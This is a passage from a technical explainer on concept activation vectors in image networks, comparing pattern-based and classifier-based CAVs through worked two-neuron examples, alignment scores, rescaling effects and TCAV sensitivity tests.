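At 0°, the shared noise affects only the second neuron, so the filter can give that neuron zero weight. At 90°, the noise affects only the first neuron, so the second can't be used to remove it. At every angle in between, the filter points in a different direction from the concept direction and separates the images better.

In an earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues gave the noise vector as $(\sin\tau, -\cos\tau)$, but the covariance matrix in their appendix corresponded to $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. The published version uses the plus sign throughout, as does the calculation above. With the minus sign, $w_2$ would be +0.83 instead of −0.83. The filter would tilt the other way by the same amount, so its cosine with the concept direction would still be 0.77.

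Pahde and colleagues prove that when two filters have the same average scores, the one with the smaller spread gives logistic regression a better expected fit. Their proof for support vector machines is narrower because it assumes both that a flat boundary separates the groups perfectly and that there are many images. In a two-neuron layer with this kind of noise, the groups would overlap if there were many images.

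The shared noise averages zero in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference of means, and the pattern-CAV is on average (1, 0) at every angle. By Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the sampling error, 50 images per group at $\tau = 45°$ would typically leave the second entry about 0.15 away from zero, which tilts the vector by roughly 9 degrees. More images would shrink this error but not the filter's 40-degree tilt. Pahde and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 neurons and 100 additional distractors. The pattern-CAV stayed close to the concept direction, but the rotated noise again pulled the support vector machine away from it.

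A distractor cancels out of the difference of means only if it is unrelated to the label. The grass in the horse pictures, for example, would remain however many pictures the analyst added. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit for brain signals that occur together. A filter can't reliably separate such signals either, and it may also put large weights on channels unrelated to any of them.

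### Multiplying one neuron's output

Filters also depend on the units in which each neuron's output happens to be expressed. Suppose that someone multiplies the output of neuron $j$ by $k$ for every image. The group means for that neuron grow by a factor of $k$, and so does the pattern-CAV's entry. A logistic classifier without a penalty can make exactly the same predictions as before by dividing its weight by $k$, because

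$$\frac{w_j}{k}\times k\,a_j = w_j\,a_j$$

If the old weights were optimal, the new ones are too, so the pattern entry grows by a factor of $k$ while the filter entry shrinks by the same factor.

In the toy experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiply the first neuron, which carries the concept, by 1,000. Suppose sampling error had made the filter (1, 0.05), only 3 degrees from the concept direction. After the multiplication, the filter's first weight is 1,000 times smaller to compensate, so the filter is (0.001, 0.05). It classifies exactly as accurately as before, but it is now almost perpendicular to the concept direction, with a cosine of 0.02.

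Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern-CAV as "invariant under feature scaling". Rescaling a neuron changes the pattern-CAV, but it still matches the concept direction because both change by the same factor, a property called equivariance. For example, if a concept adds (1, 1), multiplying the first neuron by 10 changes both the concept direction and the pattern-CAV to (10, 1). The old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.77. An earlier version of the paper attributed the invariance to Pearson correlation, which ignores scale, but the pattern-CAV uses covariance, which depends on scale.

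Rescaling neurons preserves the match between a pattern-CAV and the concept direction exactly only if the match was already perfect, and it can otherwise magnify the error. For example, if a concept adds (1, 0) and its pattern-CAV is (1, 0.2), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Multiplying the second neuron by 10 changes the CAV to (1, 2) but leaves the concept direction unchanged, so the cosine similarity falls to 0.45.

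The $1/k$ rule for filters requires best possible weights to exist, and they don't when a classifier without a penalty can separate its training images perfectly. Its weights then grow without limit, since larger weights always improve the fit a little. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, whose classifiers all separated their training images, therefore used only the direction of the weights. With ordinary training methods, that direction moves towards the one that gives the widest margin, much as in a support vector machine. A penalty also breaks the rule, because a neuron with large outputs needs only a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. In both cases, the direction still depends on the units, but not in the simple way the rule describes.

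### Writing a concept and reading it

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat the two vectors as a pair. The encoding direction describes how the network writes a concept into its activations, and corresponds to the pattern. The decoding direction describes how to read the concept out again, and corresponds to the filter. They model the activations at one position of the grid as

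$$x = \alpha\,s + \beta\,d$$

where $s$ is the encoding direction, $\alpha$ the strength of the concept, $d$ a distractor and $\beta$ its strength. A decoding direction $w$ that is perpendicular to $d$ and has $w \cdot s = 1$ returns exactly $\alpha$.

The decoding direction is useful for finding where in an image a concept appears. To test how more or less of the concept would change the network's prediction, a researcher has to move the activations along the encoding direction. Moving them along the filter (1, −0.83) from the noise example would lower the second neuron's activation, which adding the concept never does. If the rest of the network responds to that neuron, the prediction will change for a reason unrelated to the concept.

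Doumanoglou and colleagues also identify a case in which the usual covariance formula fails. Suppose every patch of an image shows either a car or a tree, and a car adds (1, 0) to the activation while a tree adds (0, 1). The mean is (1, 0) for car patches and (0, 1) for the rest, so the difference is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the car direction. The tree enters with a minus sign because every patch without a car shows a tree. Whether this is an error depends on the question, because (1, −1) correctly describes replacing a tree with a car. The FunnyBirds pairs, in which one beak replaces another, measure this kind of change.

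Their remedy is to use only patches that contain a car and compute how the activations vary with the strength of the car signal. They assume that the strengths of different concepts are independent within this group, in which case the tree no longer biases the result. The concept's strength must vary from patch to patch, because if every car added exactly (1, 0) to the activations, there would be no variation to measure.

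They built this into a method that needs no concept labels and learns many pairs of decoding and encoding directions together. A set of linear detectors, whose weights are the decoding directions, sorts the patches into clusters so that each patch belongs to only a few. For each detector, the method estimates an encoding direction from the patches it accepts. A penalty pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts, so that a tree in the patch doesn't affect the car detector's output.

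The last part of the method links the directions to the network's predictions. It shifts the activations to a point where every detector is at its decision threshold, and adjusts the directions to make the network's class prediction there as uncertain as possible. This assumes that unclear concepts go with unclear predictions, which is plausible but may not hold for every network. The researchers name the concepts afterwards by comparing the detectors with labelled images. In synthetic data with planted directions, the method recovered both members of each pair.

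### When the filter is the better choice

A filter-CAV is usually better for deciding whether an image contains a concept. In the noise example at 45 degrees, it ranks an image with the concept above one without it 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the concept direction. Someone searching a medical archive for photographs with band-aids needs an accurate ranking and doesn't need to know where the vector points. Haufe and colleagues similarly distinguish between a surgeon, who needs to know where a signal comes from, and a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, which only has to decode them accurately.

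Pahde and colleagues give post-hoc concept bottleneck models as another example. Such a model replaces the last step of a trained network. It projects each activation vector onto a set of CAVs to get one score per concept, and a new linear classifier predicts the class from those scores. An engineer can then see which concepts a prediction relied on, such as "wing" and "red". The new classifier can adjust to tilted CAVs, but it can't recover information lost when CAVs detect concepts poorly, so accurate boundaries matter more here than accurate directions.

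An engineer can also turn a pattern back into a filter by reversing the conversion formula. Haufe and colleagues recommend this when new data contain the same signal but different noise. For example, an engineer could combine a band-aid pattern computed at one clinic with the covariance matrix of another clinic's photographs to get a filter suited to the second clinic. Reversing the formula means inverting the covariance matrix, which requires either more images than neurons or a regularization penalty.

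## Scoring explanation methods by their alignment with the sample-wise directions

A set of paired images gives one sample-wise direction per pair, but an explanation method usually provides a single CAV. To compare them, Pahde and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the CAV and each sample-wise direction, then average the results. For a CAV $h$ and sample-wise directions $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the alignment score is

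$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h, h_i)$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, so every pair counts equally, no matter how much the edit changed the activations. For example, a black timestamp on a dark background hardly alters the photograph, but its direction affects the score as much as that of a clearly visible timestamp.

The three photographs from the earlier example have sample-wise directions (3, 0), (3, 4) and (4, −3). The two candidate CAVs are the difference of means, (10/3, 1/3), and the tilted filter from the rotated-noise example, (1, −0.83).

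| Sample-wise direction | Cosine with (10/3, 1/3) | Cosine with (1, −0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.995 | 0.769 |
| (3, 4) | 0.677 | −0.049 |
| (4, −3) | 0.736 | 0.999 |
| Average (alignment score) | 0.803 | 0.573 |

The filter is almost perfectly aligned with the direction for the third photograph and nearly perpendicular to the direction for the second. A CAV with a cosine of 0.573 for all three photographs would get the same score, so it helps to look at the spread of the cosines as well as their average.

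### The highest possible score

The difference of means scores only 0.803 here, but no other vector could do noticeably better. To see why, let $u$ be the CAV scaled to length 1 and $u_i$ the sample-wise directions scaled to length 1. Each cosine is then a dot product, and the average of the dot products is the dot product with the average:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot u_i = u \cdot r, \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

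Since $u$ has length 1, the score for any single vector is at most the length of $r$, and it reaches this maximum when $u$ points in the same direction as $r$.

The ceiling depends on how well the sample-wise directions agree with one another. The squared length of $r$ is the sum of $n^2$ dot products divided by $n^2$. Of these, $n$ are between a direction and itself, and each of those equals 1. The other $n(n-1)$ are between different directions, and $c$ is their average. The ceiling is therefore

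$$\lVert r \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{n + n(n-1)\,c}{n^2}} = \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

In the example, the three cosines between different directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so $c$ is 0.467 and the ceiling is 0.803. The difference of means is below the ceiling only in the fourth decimal place.

With many pairs, the ceiling is close to $\sqrt{c}$, so a middling score can come from a poor CAV or from sample-wise directions that disagree. Suppose a CAV scores 0.4 on a thousand pairs. If all the directions agree, the CAV is 66 degrees away from them and an engineer should look for a better one. But if the directions have an average cosine of only 0.16 with each other, 0.4 is about the highest score any vector can get, and the engineer might try another layer or use several vectors instead. Dividing the score by the ceiling distinguishes these cases, because the result is the cosine between the CAV and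 $r$, the direction that the pairs share.

The difference of means isn't always close to the ceiling, because longer differences influence it more, whereas the alignment score counts all pairs equally. If two pairs have the difference (1, 0) and a third has (0, 10), the difference of means points mostly along the second axis and scores 0.46, compared with a ceiling of 0.75.

Using a small number of pairs can also inflate a score. If the sample-wise directions are all perpendicular to each other, $c$ is zero and the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 pairs but 0.32 for ten. A CAV fitted and scored on the same ten pairs could therefore get 0.32 even though the pairs have no direction in common. Scoring the CAV on pairs that weren't used to fit it avoids this.

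### Scores expected by chance

The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with $m$ neurons they average $1/m$. A random vector therefore has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, positive or negative, with any given direction. For a pooled layer with 512 neurons, this is 0.044. The alignment score of a random vector is typically $1/\sqrt{m}$ times the ceiling, or 0.035 if the ceiling is 0.8.

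This baseline is probably too low for real CAVs, because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. If nearly all the variation between images lay along 20 equally strong directions, two unrelated differences between images would typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, even in a layer with 512 neurons. A score of 0.2 may therefore be ordinary for a CAV fitted to a meaningless concept, even though it is high for a random vector. One could get a more realistic baseline by splitting ordinary images into two random groups, fitting CAVs to them in the usual way and scoring those CAVs against the same pairs.

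### Results across layers and networks

Pahde and colleagues measured alignment and separability at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, using the stamped skin photographs, the brightened X-rays and FunnyBirds. They compared the pattern-CAV with a filter-CAV from a support vector machine (SVM). The pattern-CAV had a significantly higher alignment score at every layer on all three datasets, but the filter-CAV generally had a higher AUC.

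They then added three more kinds of filter-CAV, from lasso, logistic and ridge regression, and six more convolutional networks: ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2. They tested all six networks on every dataset except FunnyBirds, where they left out ResNet50. The trends were the same, so the result is unlikely to be specific to VGG16 or SVMs.

To find out what each timestamp CAV responds to, the researchers took the neurons with the largest entries in it and retrieved the image regions that mattered most to those neurons. For the pattern-CAV, these regions mainly showed the timestamp. All four filter-CAVs also gave large weights to neurons that respond to things unrelated to the timestamp. The pattern-CAV put a larger share of its total weight on its top few neurons than the filter-CAVs did.

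Filter-CAVs align poorly partly because neurons differ in the scale of their outputs. Pahde and colleagues refitted the CAVs after centring the activations (subtracting each neuron's mean), dividing them by each neuron's maximum, or doing both. Rescaling improved the alignment of the filter-CAVs, though many analysts skip this step. The pattern-CAV still scored higher, including in two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a separate check on three of the networks, the entries of the filter-CAVs were furthest from the true direction for the neurons whose activations varied most. The pattern-CAVs showed no such trend.

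### Fewer images, wrong labels and no labels

An engineer may have only a few images of an artifact, and some may be mislabelled. Pahde and colleagues simulated both problems with the timestamp in VGG16. As they reduced the number of stamped images, the pattern-CAV remained more accurate than the filter-CAVs. As they labelled more clean images as stamped, the filter-CAVs deteriorated quickly, but the pattern-CAV's alignment stayed high.

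The second result follows from the arithmetic of means. Suppose that a share $q$ of the images labelled "with" are really ordinary images without the concept. If $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are the true group means, the mean of the mislabelled group is $(1-q)\,m^{+} + q\,m^{-}$. Subtracting $m^{-}$ leaves

$$(1-q)\,(m^{+} - m^{-})$$

The difference gets shorter but keeps its direction, so its cosine with any other vector is unchanged. This is true only if the mislabelled images are a random selection. If they all showed a ruler that someone had mistaken for a timestamp, the ruler would become part of the CAV. Even random mistakes affect an SVM more, because in a layer with enough neurons it can put the mislabelled images on the "with" side, but only by relying on accidental features that distinguish them from other clean images.

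*ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the image regions that a network associates with a concept, also uses the difference of means. It cites a 2019 finding that this vector is more robust to perturbations than the weights of a classifier such as an SVM.

Pahde and colleagues also tested CRAFT, a method that finds directions without concept labels. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, where neither the weights nor the entries of the directions can be negative. They ran CRAFT on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and compared every direction it found with the true timestamp direction. The best one scored higher than the SVM's CAV but lower than the pattern-CAV.

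This comparison favors CRAFT in one way, because the researchers used the ground truth to identify its best direction. An engineer without paired images would have to inspect the directions by eye and might pick one that does not represent the timestamp. But CRAFT's directions cannot have negative entries, which puts it at a disadvantage. If adding a stamp changes the activations by (4, −3), the closest direction without a negative entry is (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8.

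### CAVs from paired and ordinary images

Bareeva and colleagues compared CAVs from two kinds of training data. They fitted the first kind to 1,000 pairs of images with and without the artifact, the same pairs that gave them the sample-wise directions. They fitted the second kind in the conventional way, to ordinary dataset images in which the artifact was already present or absent. The filter-CAVs came from linear SVMs. The researchers tested the last convolutional layer of three networks, and got these alignment scores:

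| Network | Artifact | Pattern, paired images | Filter, paired images | Pattern, ordinary images | Filter, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18 | Reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18 | Band-aid | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| ResNet18 | Skin marker | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.089 |
| VGG16 | Green box | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.119 |
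| VGG16 | Reflection | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | Skin marker | 0.608 | 0.128 | 0.443 | 0.121 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Green box | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin marker | 0.440 | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

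The green box is the object added to FunnyBirds scenes, and the other three artifacts come from the skin photographs. With paired images, the pattern-CAV scored higher in all 12 cases, averaging 0.63 against 0.14 for the filter-CAV. With ordinary images, it scored higher in nine cases, averaging 0.39 against 0.17. Several researchers worked on both this study and the one by Pahde and colleagues, so this is not a fully independent replication.

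No vector can score above the ceiling, so each score for paired images also sets a minimum for $c$, the average cosine between different sample-wise directions. For reflections in VGG16, $c$ must be at least 0.84, so adding a reflection moves most photographs in similar directions. For band-aids in ResNet18, the minimum is only 0.16. If the pattern-CAV is close to the ceiling there, as it often will be, the directions for two band-aid photographs are typically about 80 degrees apart. The pattern-CAV would then be nearly the best single vector available but would still describe the effect on most individual photographs poorly. This would cast doubt on the assumption that the network has one band-aid direction.

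Dividing the score of a CAV computed from ordinary images by the score of the pattern-CAV computed from paired images gives an upper limit on the cosine between the first CAV and the direction the pairs share. For the green box in EfficientNet-B0, the limit for the pattern-CAV is 0.99, so ordinary images may be almost as good as pairs. For the same object in VGG16, the limit is only 0.44, so the pattern-CAV from ordinary images must be at least 64 degrees from the shared direction. The pattern-CAV from pairs does nearly as well in VGG16 as in EfficientNet-B0.

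For the green box in EfficientNet-B0, the filter-CAV from ordinary images scored 0.002, so it was nearly perpendicular to the average effect of adding the box. Yet an SVM of the same kind, which Bareeva and colleagues trained on the same layer for another part of the study, detected the box in held-out images with 90% accuracy. A classifier can evidently detect an artifact well without providing a good direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without paired images, using measures such as how well a CAV locates the concept within an image.

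### The circularity objection

For paired images, the pattern-CAV is the average of the sample-wise directions, so Bareeva and colleagues are comparing an average with the vectors used to compute it. The pattern-CAV should therefore score well, and a filter could do better only on unusual data, such as when a few differences are much longer than the rest. This makes the pattern-CAV's lead on paired images weak evidence that it is the better method.

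Separability has the same problem, but it favors filter-CAVs. Each method does best on the measure closest to what it optimizes, and a filter-CAV comes from a classifier trained to separate the groups, so its higher AUC is also unsurprising.

One reply is that the pattern-CAV still scores higher in nine of 12 comparisons when it is computed from ordinary images. This is a much better test, because the pairs aren't used to compute the pattern-CAV and a high score isn't guaranteed. The result is some evidence in its favor, although one of the nine comparisons (0.166 against 0.156) is almost a tie.

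The pattern-CAV's three losses all involve the skin photographs in EfficientNet-B0. For band-aids and skin markers, both methods scored so close to zero that the order hardly matters, but for reflections the filter-CAV had a clear lead. A likely cause of the pattern-CAV's low scores is that each artifact occurs mostly with particular diagnoses, so the difference of means also includes differences between lesions. This could happen in any network, so it doesn't explain why the pattern-CAV did so much better in VGG16, where it scored 0.482 for band-aids and 0.443 for skin markers. An engineer with a new network and no paired images can't tell in advance whether the pattern-CAV will score well.

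More fundamentally, the scores depend on how the concept direction is defined, even with ordinary images. The pattern-CAV estimates an average difference in activations, and the researchers define the true direction as a difference in activations. A high score therefore shows that the estimate is accurate, but not that this difference is the right definition of the concept direction. Someone who defined it as the vector that best detects the concept would rank the methods in the opposite order.

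The definition suits the way analysts use CAVs, as stand-ins for adding the concept to the image. A low score is therefore informative regardless of how the pattern-CAV scores. A filter-CAV that scores 0.10 points in a direction that has little to do with how the edit changes the activations.

A second reply is that pattern-CAVs also do better in downstream tests, such as correcting a network that relies on timestamps. These tests avoid the circularity only if they measure something other than agreement with the sample-wise directions. The corrected network's accuracy on stamped photographs meets this condition, but a TCAV score computed with the sample-wise directions doesn't, because it uses the disputed definition again. The accuracy results mostly favour pattern-CAVs, though Pahde and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that several filter-CAVs worked as well or better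 for ResNet18 on the brightened X-rays.

### How the units of each neuron affect the score

Multiplying one neuron's output by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 does not change the output of a network such as VGG16 for any image. But it can change the alignment scores and the ranking of the explanation methods.

Doing this to the second neuron in the three-photograph example changes the sample-wise directions to (3, 0), (3, 40) and (4, −30) and lowers their ceiling from 0.803 to 0.402. The difference of means becomes (10/3, 10/3). The filter's second weight shrinks by a factor of 10 to keep the filter's output the same, so the filter becomes (1, −0.083).

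| CAV | Score in the original units | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.803 | 0.286 |
| Tilted filter | 0.573 | 0.401 |

The filter now scores higher, although the network's behaviour has not changed. The difference of means is still the average of the sample-wise directions, but the long second and third directions now dominate it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat this as a general problem. Rotating all activation vectors together or multiplying every neuron by the same positive number leaves cosine similarities unchanged, but rescaling neurons by different amounts changes them. They argue that a quantity that changes while the network's function stays the same depends on the particular parameters used to express that function. By this standard, an alignment score in VGG16 partly reflects the scale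 that training happened to give each neuron.

They also point out that filters and concept directions are different kinds of object, although both can be written as lists of $m$ numbers. A concept direction is a displacement that can be added to an activation vector, while a filter is a function that maps an activation vector to a number. Comparing the two therefore requires choosing an inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, which is a rule for multiplying vectors that determines lengths and angles.

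*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed another rule for language models. A language model's last step is to score each possible next word by the dot product of a vector for the preceding text and a vector for that word. Multiplying all the text vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the word vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every score the same but can change the angles between word vectors, so ordinary cosine similarities between them are partly arbitrary.

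To fix the angles, Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary independently, such as the gender of a word and its language, to be perpendicular. They call the result the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an explicit version based on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

This is the same as whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues estimate a concept direction in a familiar way, by averaging the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen".

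The method doesn't transfer directly to image networks. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), it is limited to binary concepts that a pair of single words can express, and an image classifier has no vocabulary. A natural substitute for $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over a set of images. Rescaling a neuron would then change both $\Sigma$ and the vectors, and these changes would cancel in a comparison of two displacements.

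The rotated-noise example shows how much this choice matters. At 45 degrees, the concept direction is (1, 0), the best filter is (1, −0.83), and the covariance matrix within each group is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the ordinary dot product, the cosine between the filter and the concept direction is 0.77. If we use the inner product defined by $\Sigma^{-1}$ and treat the filter as a displacement, the cosine rises to 0.96. If we first convert the filter into a displacement, as Yao and colleagues say we should, it is exactly 1. For this inner product, the conversion is multiplication by $\Sigma$, which gives (0.18, 0). Haufe and colleagues use the same formula to turn a filter into a pattern. The filter's tilt disappears because the conversion accounts for the noise that caused it.

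Low scores for filter-CAVs can still reflect real misalignment, because analysts usually add the raw weights to the activations without converting them, and the score describes the vector they use. But the size of the gap between two methods depends on the inner product, so a difference such as 0.62 against 0.34 is meaningful only for a particular choice of units.

Researchers dispute whether the causal inner product is the right one. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that the perpendicular concepts reported by Park and colleagues appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of axes, most vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can make them more so. This weakens the evidence that the causal inner product reveals how a model organizes its concepts, but cosines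 based on a covariance matrix still don't depend on the units of each neuron.

Those cosines also have drawbacks. They depend on which images the analyst used to compute $\Sigma$. Inverting $\Sigma$ may again require a regularization penalty, whose strength the analyst has to choose. Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations vary little, where estimates are most vulnerable to noise.

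An analyst could also keep the ordinary cosine, arguing that an engineer wants to know about one particular trained network. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion should show that the result is stable across training runs. For alignment scores, this would mean training the same network several times from different random starting points and checking whether the same method scores highest each time.

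## Checking sensitivity tests and model corrections against the sample-wise directions

A network can represent a concept without using it. Adding a ruler to skin photographs may shift a layer's activations in a consistent way but change no diagnosis, because the head doesn't respond to that shift. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the accuracy of a CAV's classifier as the measure of whether the layer encodes the concept, and the TCAV sensitivity as the measure of whether the network's prediction depends on it.

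The alignment score can't show whether the model's output depends on a concept. It compares a CAV with a change in the activations and doesn't use the head, so a CAV can have a perfect score for a concept that affects no prediction. To test for dependence, an analyst has to include the head in the calculation.

### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

The gradient of a class score is a list with one number per neuron, which gives the rate at which the class score rises as that neuron's activation increases. The TCAV sensitivity of an image $x$ is the dot product of this gradient with the CAV $h$:

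$$S(x) = \nabla f(a(x)) \cdot h$$

where $f$ is the part of the head that computes the class score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.01 along the CAV raises the class score by about 0.004.

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity. Kim and colleagues compute it over all images of a class, such as all zebras, while Pahde and colleagues use the images that contain the concept. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score in nearly every image, a score near 0 means that it rarely does, and 0.5 is supposed to mean that it has no overall influence. Pahde and colleagues often give the distance from this neutral value instead:

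$$\Delta\text{TCAV} = \lvert \text{TCAV} - 0.5 \rvert$$

The distance runs from 0 to 0.5 and discards the sign. TCAV scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both have a distance of 0.4, although the first concept mostly raises the class score and the second mostly lowers it.

The TCAV score also ignores how large each sensitivity is, as Kim and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed it. Schnoor and colleagues point out that it counts a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one. If a class score doesn't respond to a concept in any image, the TCAV score is therefore 0 instead of 0.5, and the distance is as large as it can be.

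### A model that ignores the concept

Pahde and colleagues test the method on a two-neuron example in which the sensitivity should be zero. A linear model separates class A from class B with the weights (1, −1), so its output is the first activation minus the second. A concept that occurs in some class A images adds (1, 1) to the activations, which leaves the output unchanged.

A filter-CAV for this concept depends on the noise. Suppose that the two neurons have independent noise, with a variance of 1.1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The best filter divides the concept's effect on each neuron by that neuron's noise variance, which gives weights proportional to (1, 11). Scaled to length 1, this filter has a sensitivity of

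$$\frac{(1, -1)\cdot(1, 11)}{\sqrt{1^2 + 11^2}} = -0.91$$

so the concept appears to lower the output considerably. If the first neuron is the quiet one instead, the filter is (11, 1) and the sensitivity is +0.91. Only when the noise is equally strong in both neurons does the filter give the correct answer, zero. Pahde and colleagues rotated the noise through 180 degrees and found that the filter-CAV's sensitivity varied with the angle, while the pattern-CAV's stayed at zero.

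Small errors in the CAV barely change the plotted sensitivity, but they can completely change the TCAV score. A pattern-CAV computed from a limited number of images might be (1.02, 0.98), which gives a small positive sensitivity. Because the model is linear, every image has that same sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1. With another sample, the CAV might be (0.98, 1.02), and the score would be 0. A TCAV score from one pattern-CAV is therefore as arbitrary here as one from a filter-CAV.

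The two methods differ once an analyst refits the CAV many times. About half of the pattern-CAVs will score 1 and the rest 0, so the average will be close to 0.5 and the usual significance test will normally find no influence. The filter-CAV will be close to (1, 11) and score 0 every time, so the same test will find a strong negative influence that doesn't exist.

Schnoor and colleagues show that using more images for each CAV doesn't stabilize the TCAV score of a neutral concept. The CAV becomes more stable, but its sensitivity remains as likely to fall just above zero as just below it, so the score stays unpredictable. Scores for concepts with a clear influence do become more stable. In a ResNet50 network, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found that the variance of the TCAV scores fell roughly in proportion to the number of random images. The curve fitted to one layer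 gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 50 random images.

To avoid the coin flip, Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes/no vote with a gradual one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $\tau_i$ estimates how much the sensitivity of image $i$ would vary if the analyst computed the CAV again from new samples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and one two standard deviations above zero counts as 0.98.

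This accounts for random error in the CAV but doesn't correct a consistent tilt, so the filter (1, 11) would still get a score near 0. Schnoor and colleagues saw a similar limit on a dataset of bird photographs. They compared scores from ordinary pattern-CAVs with a reference that gave each species equal weight. As they increased the number of images per CAV from 40 to 400, the scores varied less, but the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly. An ordinary CAV for a bird's attribute partly reflects which species tend to have it, and this bias became easier to see as the random error shrank.

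### Linear heads and measured changes

In the toy example every image had the same sensitivity, and this is true of any linear head. If the class score is $f(a) = w \cdot a + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so the sensitivity to a CAV $h$ is $w \cdot h$. The TCAV score of a single CAV is therefore either 0 or 1.

Sample-wise directions don't have this restriction, because each image has its own. For a linear head, the gradient times the sample-wise direction is exactly the change in the class score that the edit causes:

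$$w \cdot h_i = w \cdot a(x_i^{+}) - w \cdot a(x_i^{-}) = f(a(x_i^{+})) - f(a(x_i^{-}))$$

The three photographs from earlier illustrate this for a head with weights (1, −1) and $b = 0$.

| Photograph | Sample-wise direction | Output without the stamp | Output with the stamp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | (4, −3) | −3 | 4 | 7 |

The stamp raises the output in two of the three photographs, so the TCAV score with sample-wise directions is 0.67. The difference of means, (10/3, 1/3), gives a sensitivity of 3 for every photograph, so its TCAV score is 1. That sensitivity equals the average of the three changes, but the score does not show that the stamp lowers the output for photograph 2.

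For a nonlinear head, the gradient times the direction only approximates the change in class score, because the gradient can change between the two versions of the image. Suppose the class score equals the first neuron's activation up to 4 and stays at 4 beyond that. The stamp raises this activation from 2 to 5 in photograph 2, so the class score rises from 2 to 4, a change of 2. The gradient is (1, 0) at the unstamped photograph, which gives an estimate of 3, and (0, 0) at the stamped one, which gives an estimate of 0.

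Pahde and colleagues define the TCAV score over images that contain the concept, so they would take the gradient at the stamped photograph and count it as not positive. A network can therefore appear not to depend on a concept that has already pushed its confidence close to the maximum. An analyst who has both images can avoid the gradient approximation by running them through the whole network and subtracting the outputs, as some other benchmarks do.

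### Birds with one defining part

To test TCAV scores on real networks, a researcher needs to know in advance whether the network uses the concept. Pahde and colleagues used their FunnyBirds dataset, where each class can be identified only by its defining part, so a TCAV score of 0.5 for that part would be wrong.

The sensitivity test computed the TCAV score of each class's defining part over that class's images, then averaged the scores' distances from 0.5 across the ten classes. With the pattern-CAV, this average reached its maximum of 0.5 at the last convolutional layer of VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18. The filter-CAVs reached this maximum only on ResNet18.

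Most of the filter-CAVs detected their part in unseen images with over 90% accuracy, so poor classifiers can't explain the shortfall. The layers clearly encoded the parts, and the networks had to use them, but the sensitivity test didn't fully reflect this.

Maps of where the sensitivity comes from in the image suggest why. To make one, an analyst multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds up the products at each grid position. With the pattern-CAV, the positive values lay on the defining part. With the filter-CAVs, noise covered the rest of the picture, and for wings in VGG16 its negative values outweighed the positive ones on the wing. For example, if four positions on the wing contribute +1 each and 45 other positions contribute −0.1 each, the total is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the wing appears to lower the score of its own class.

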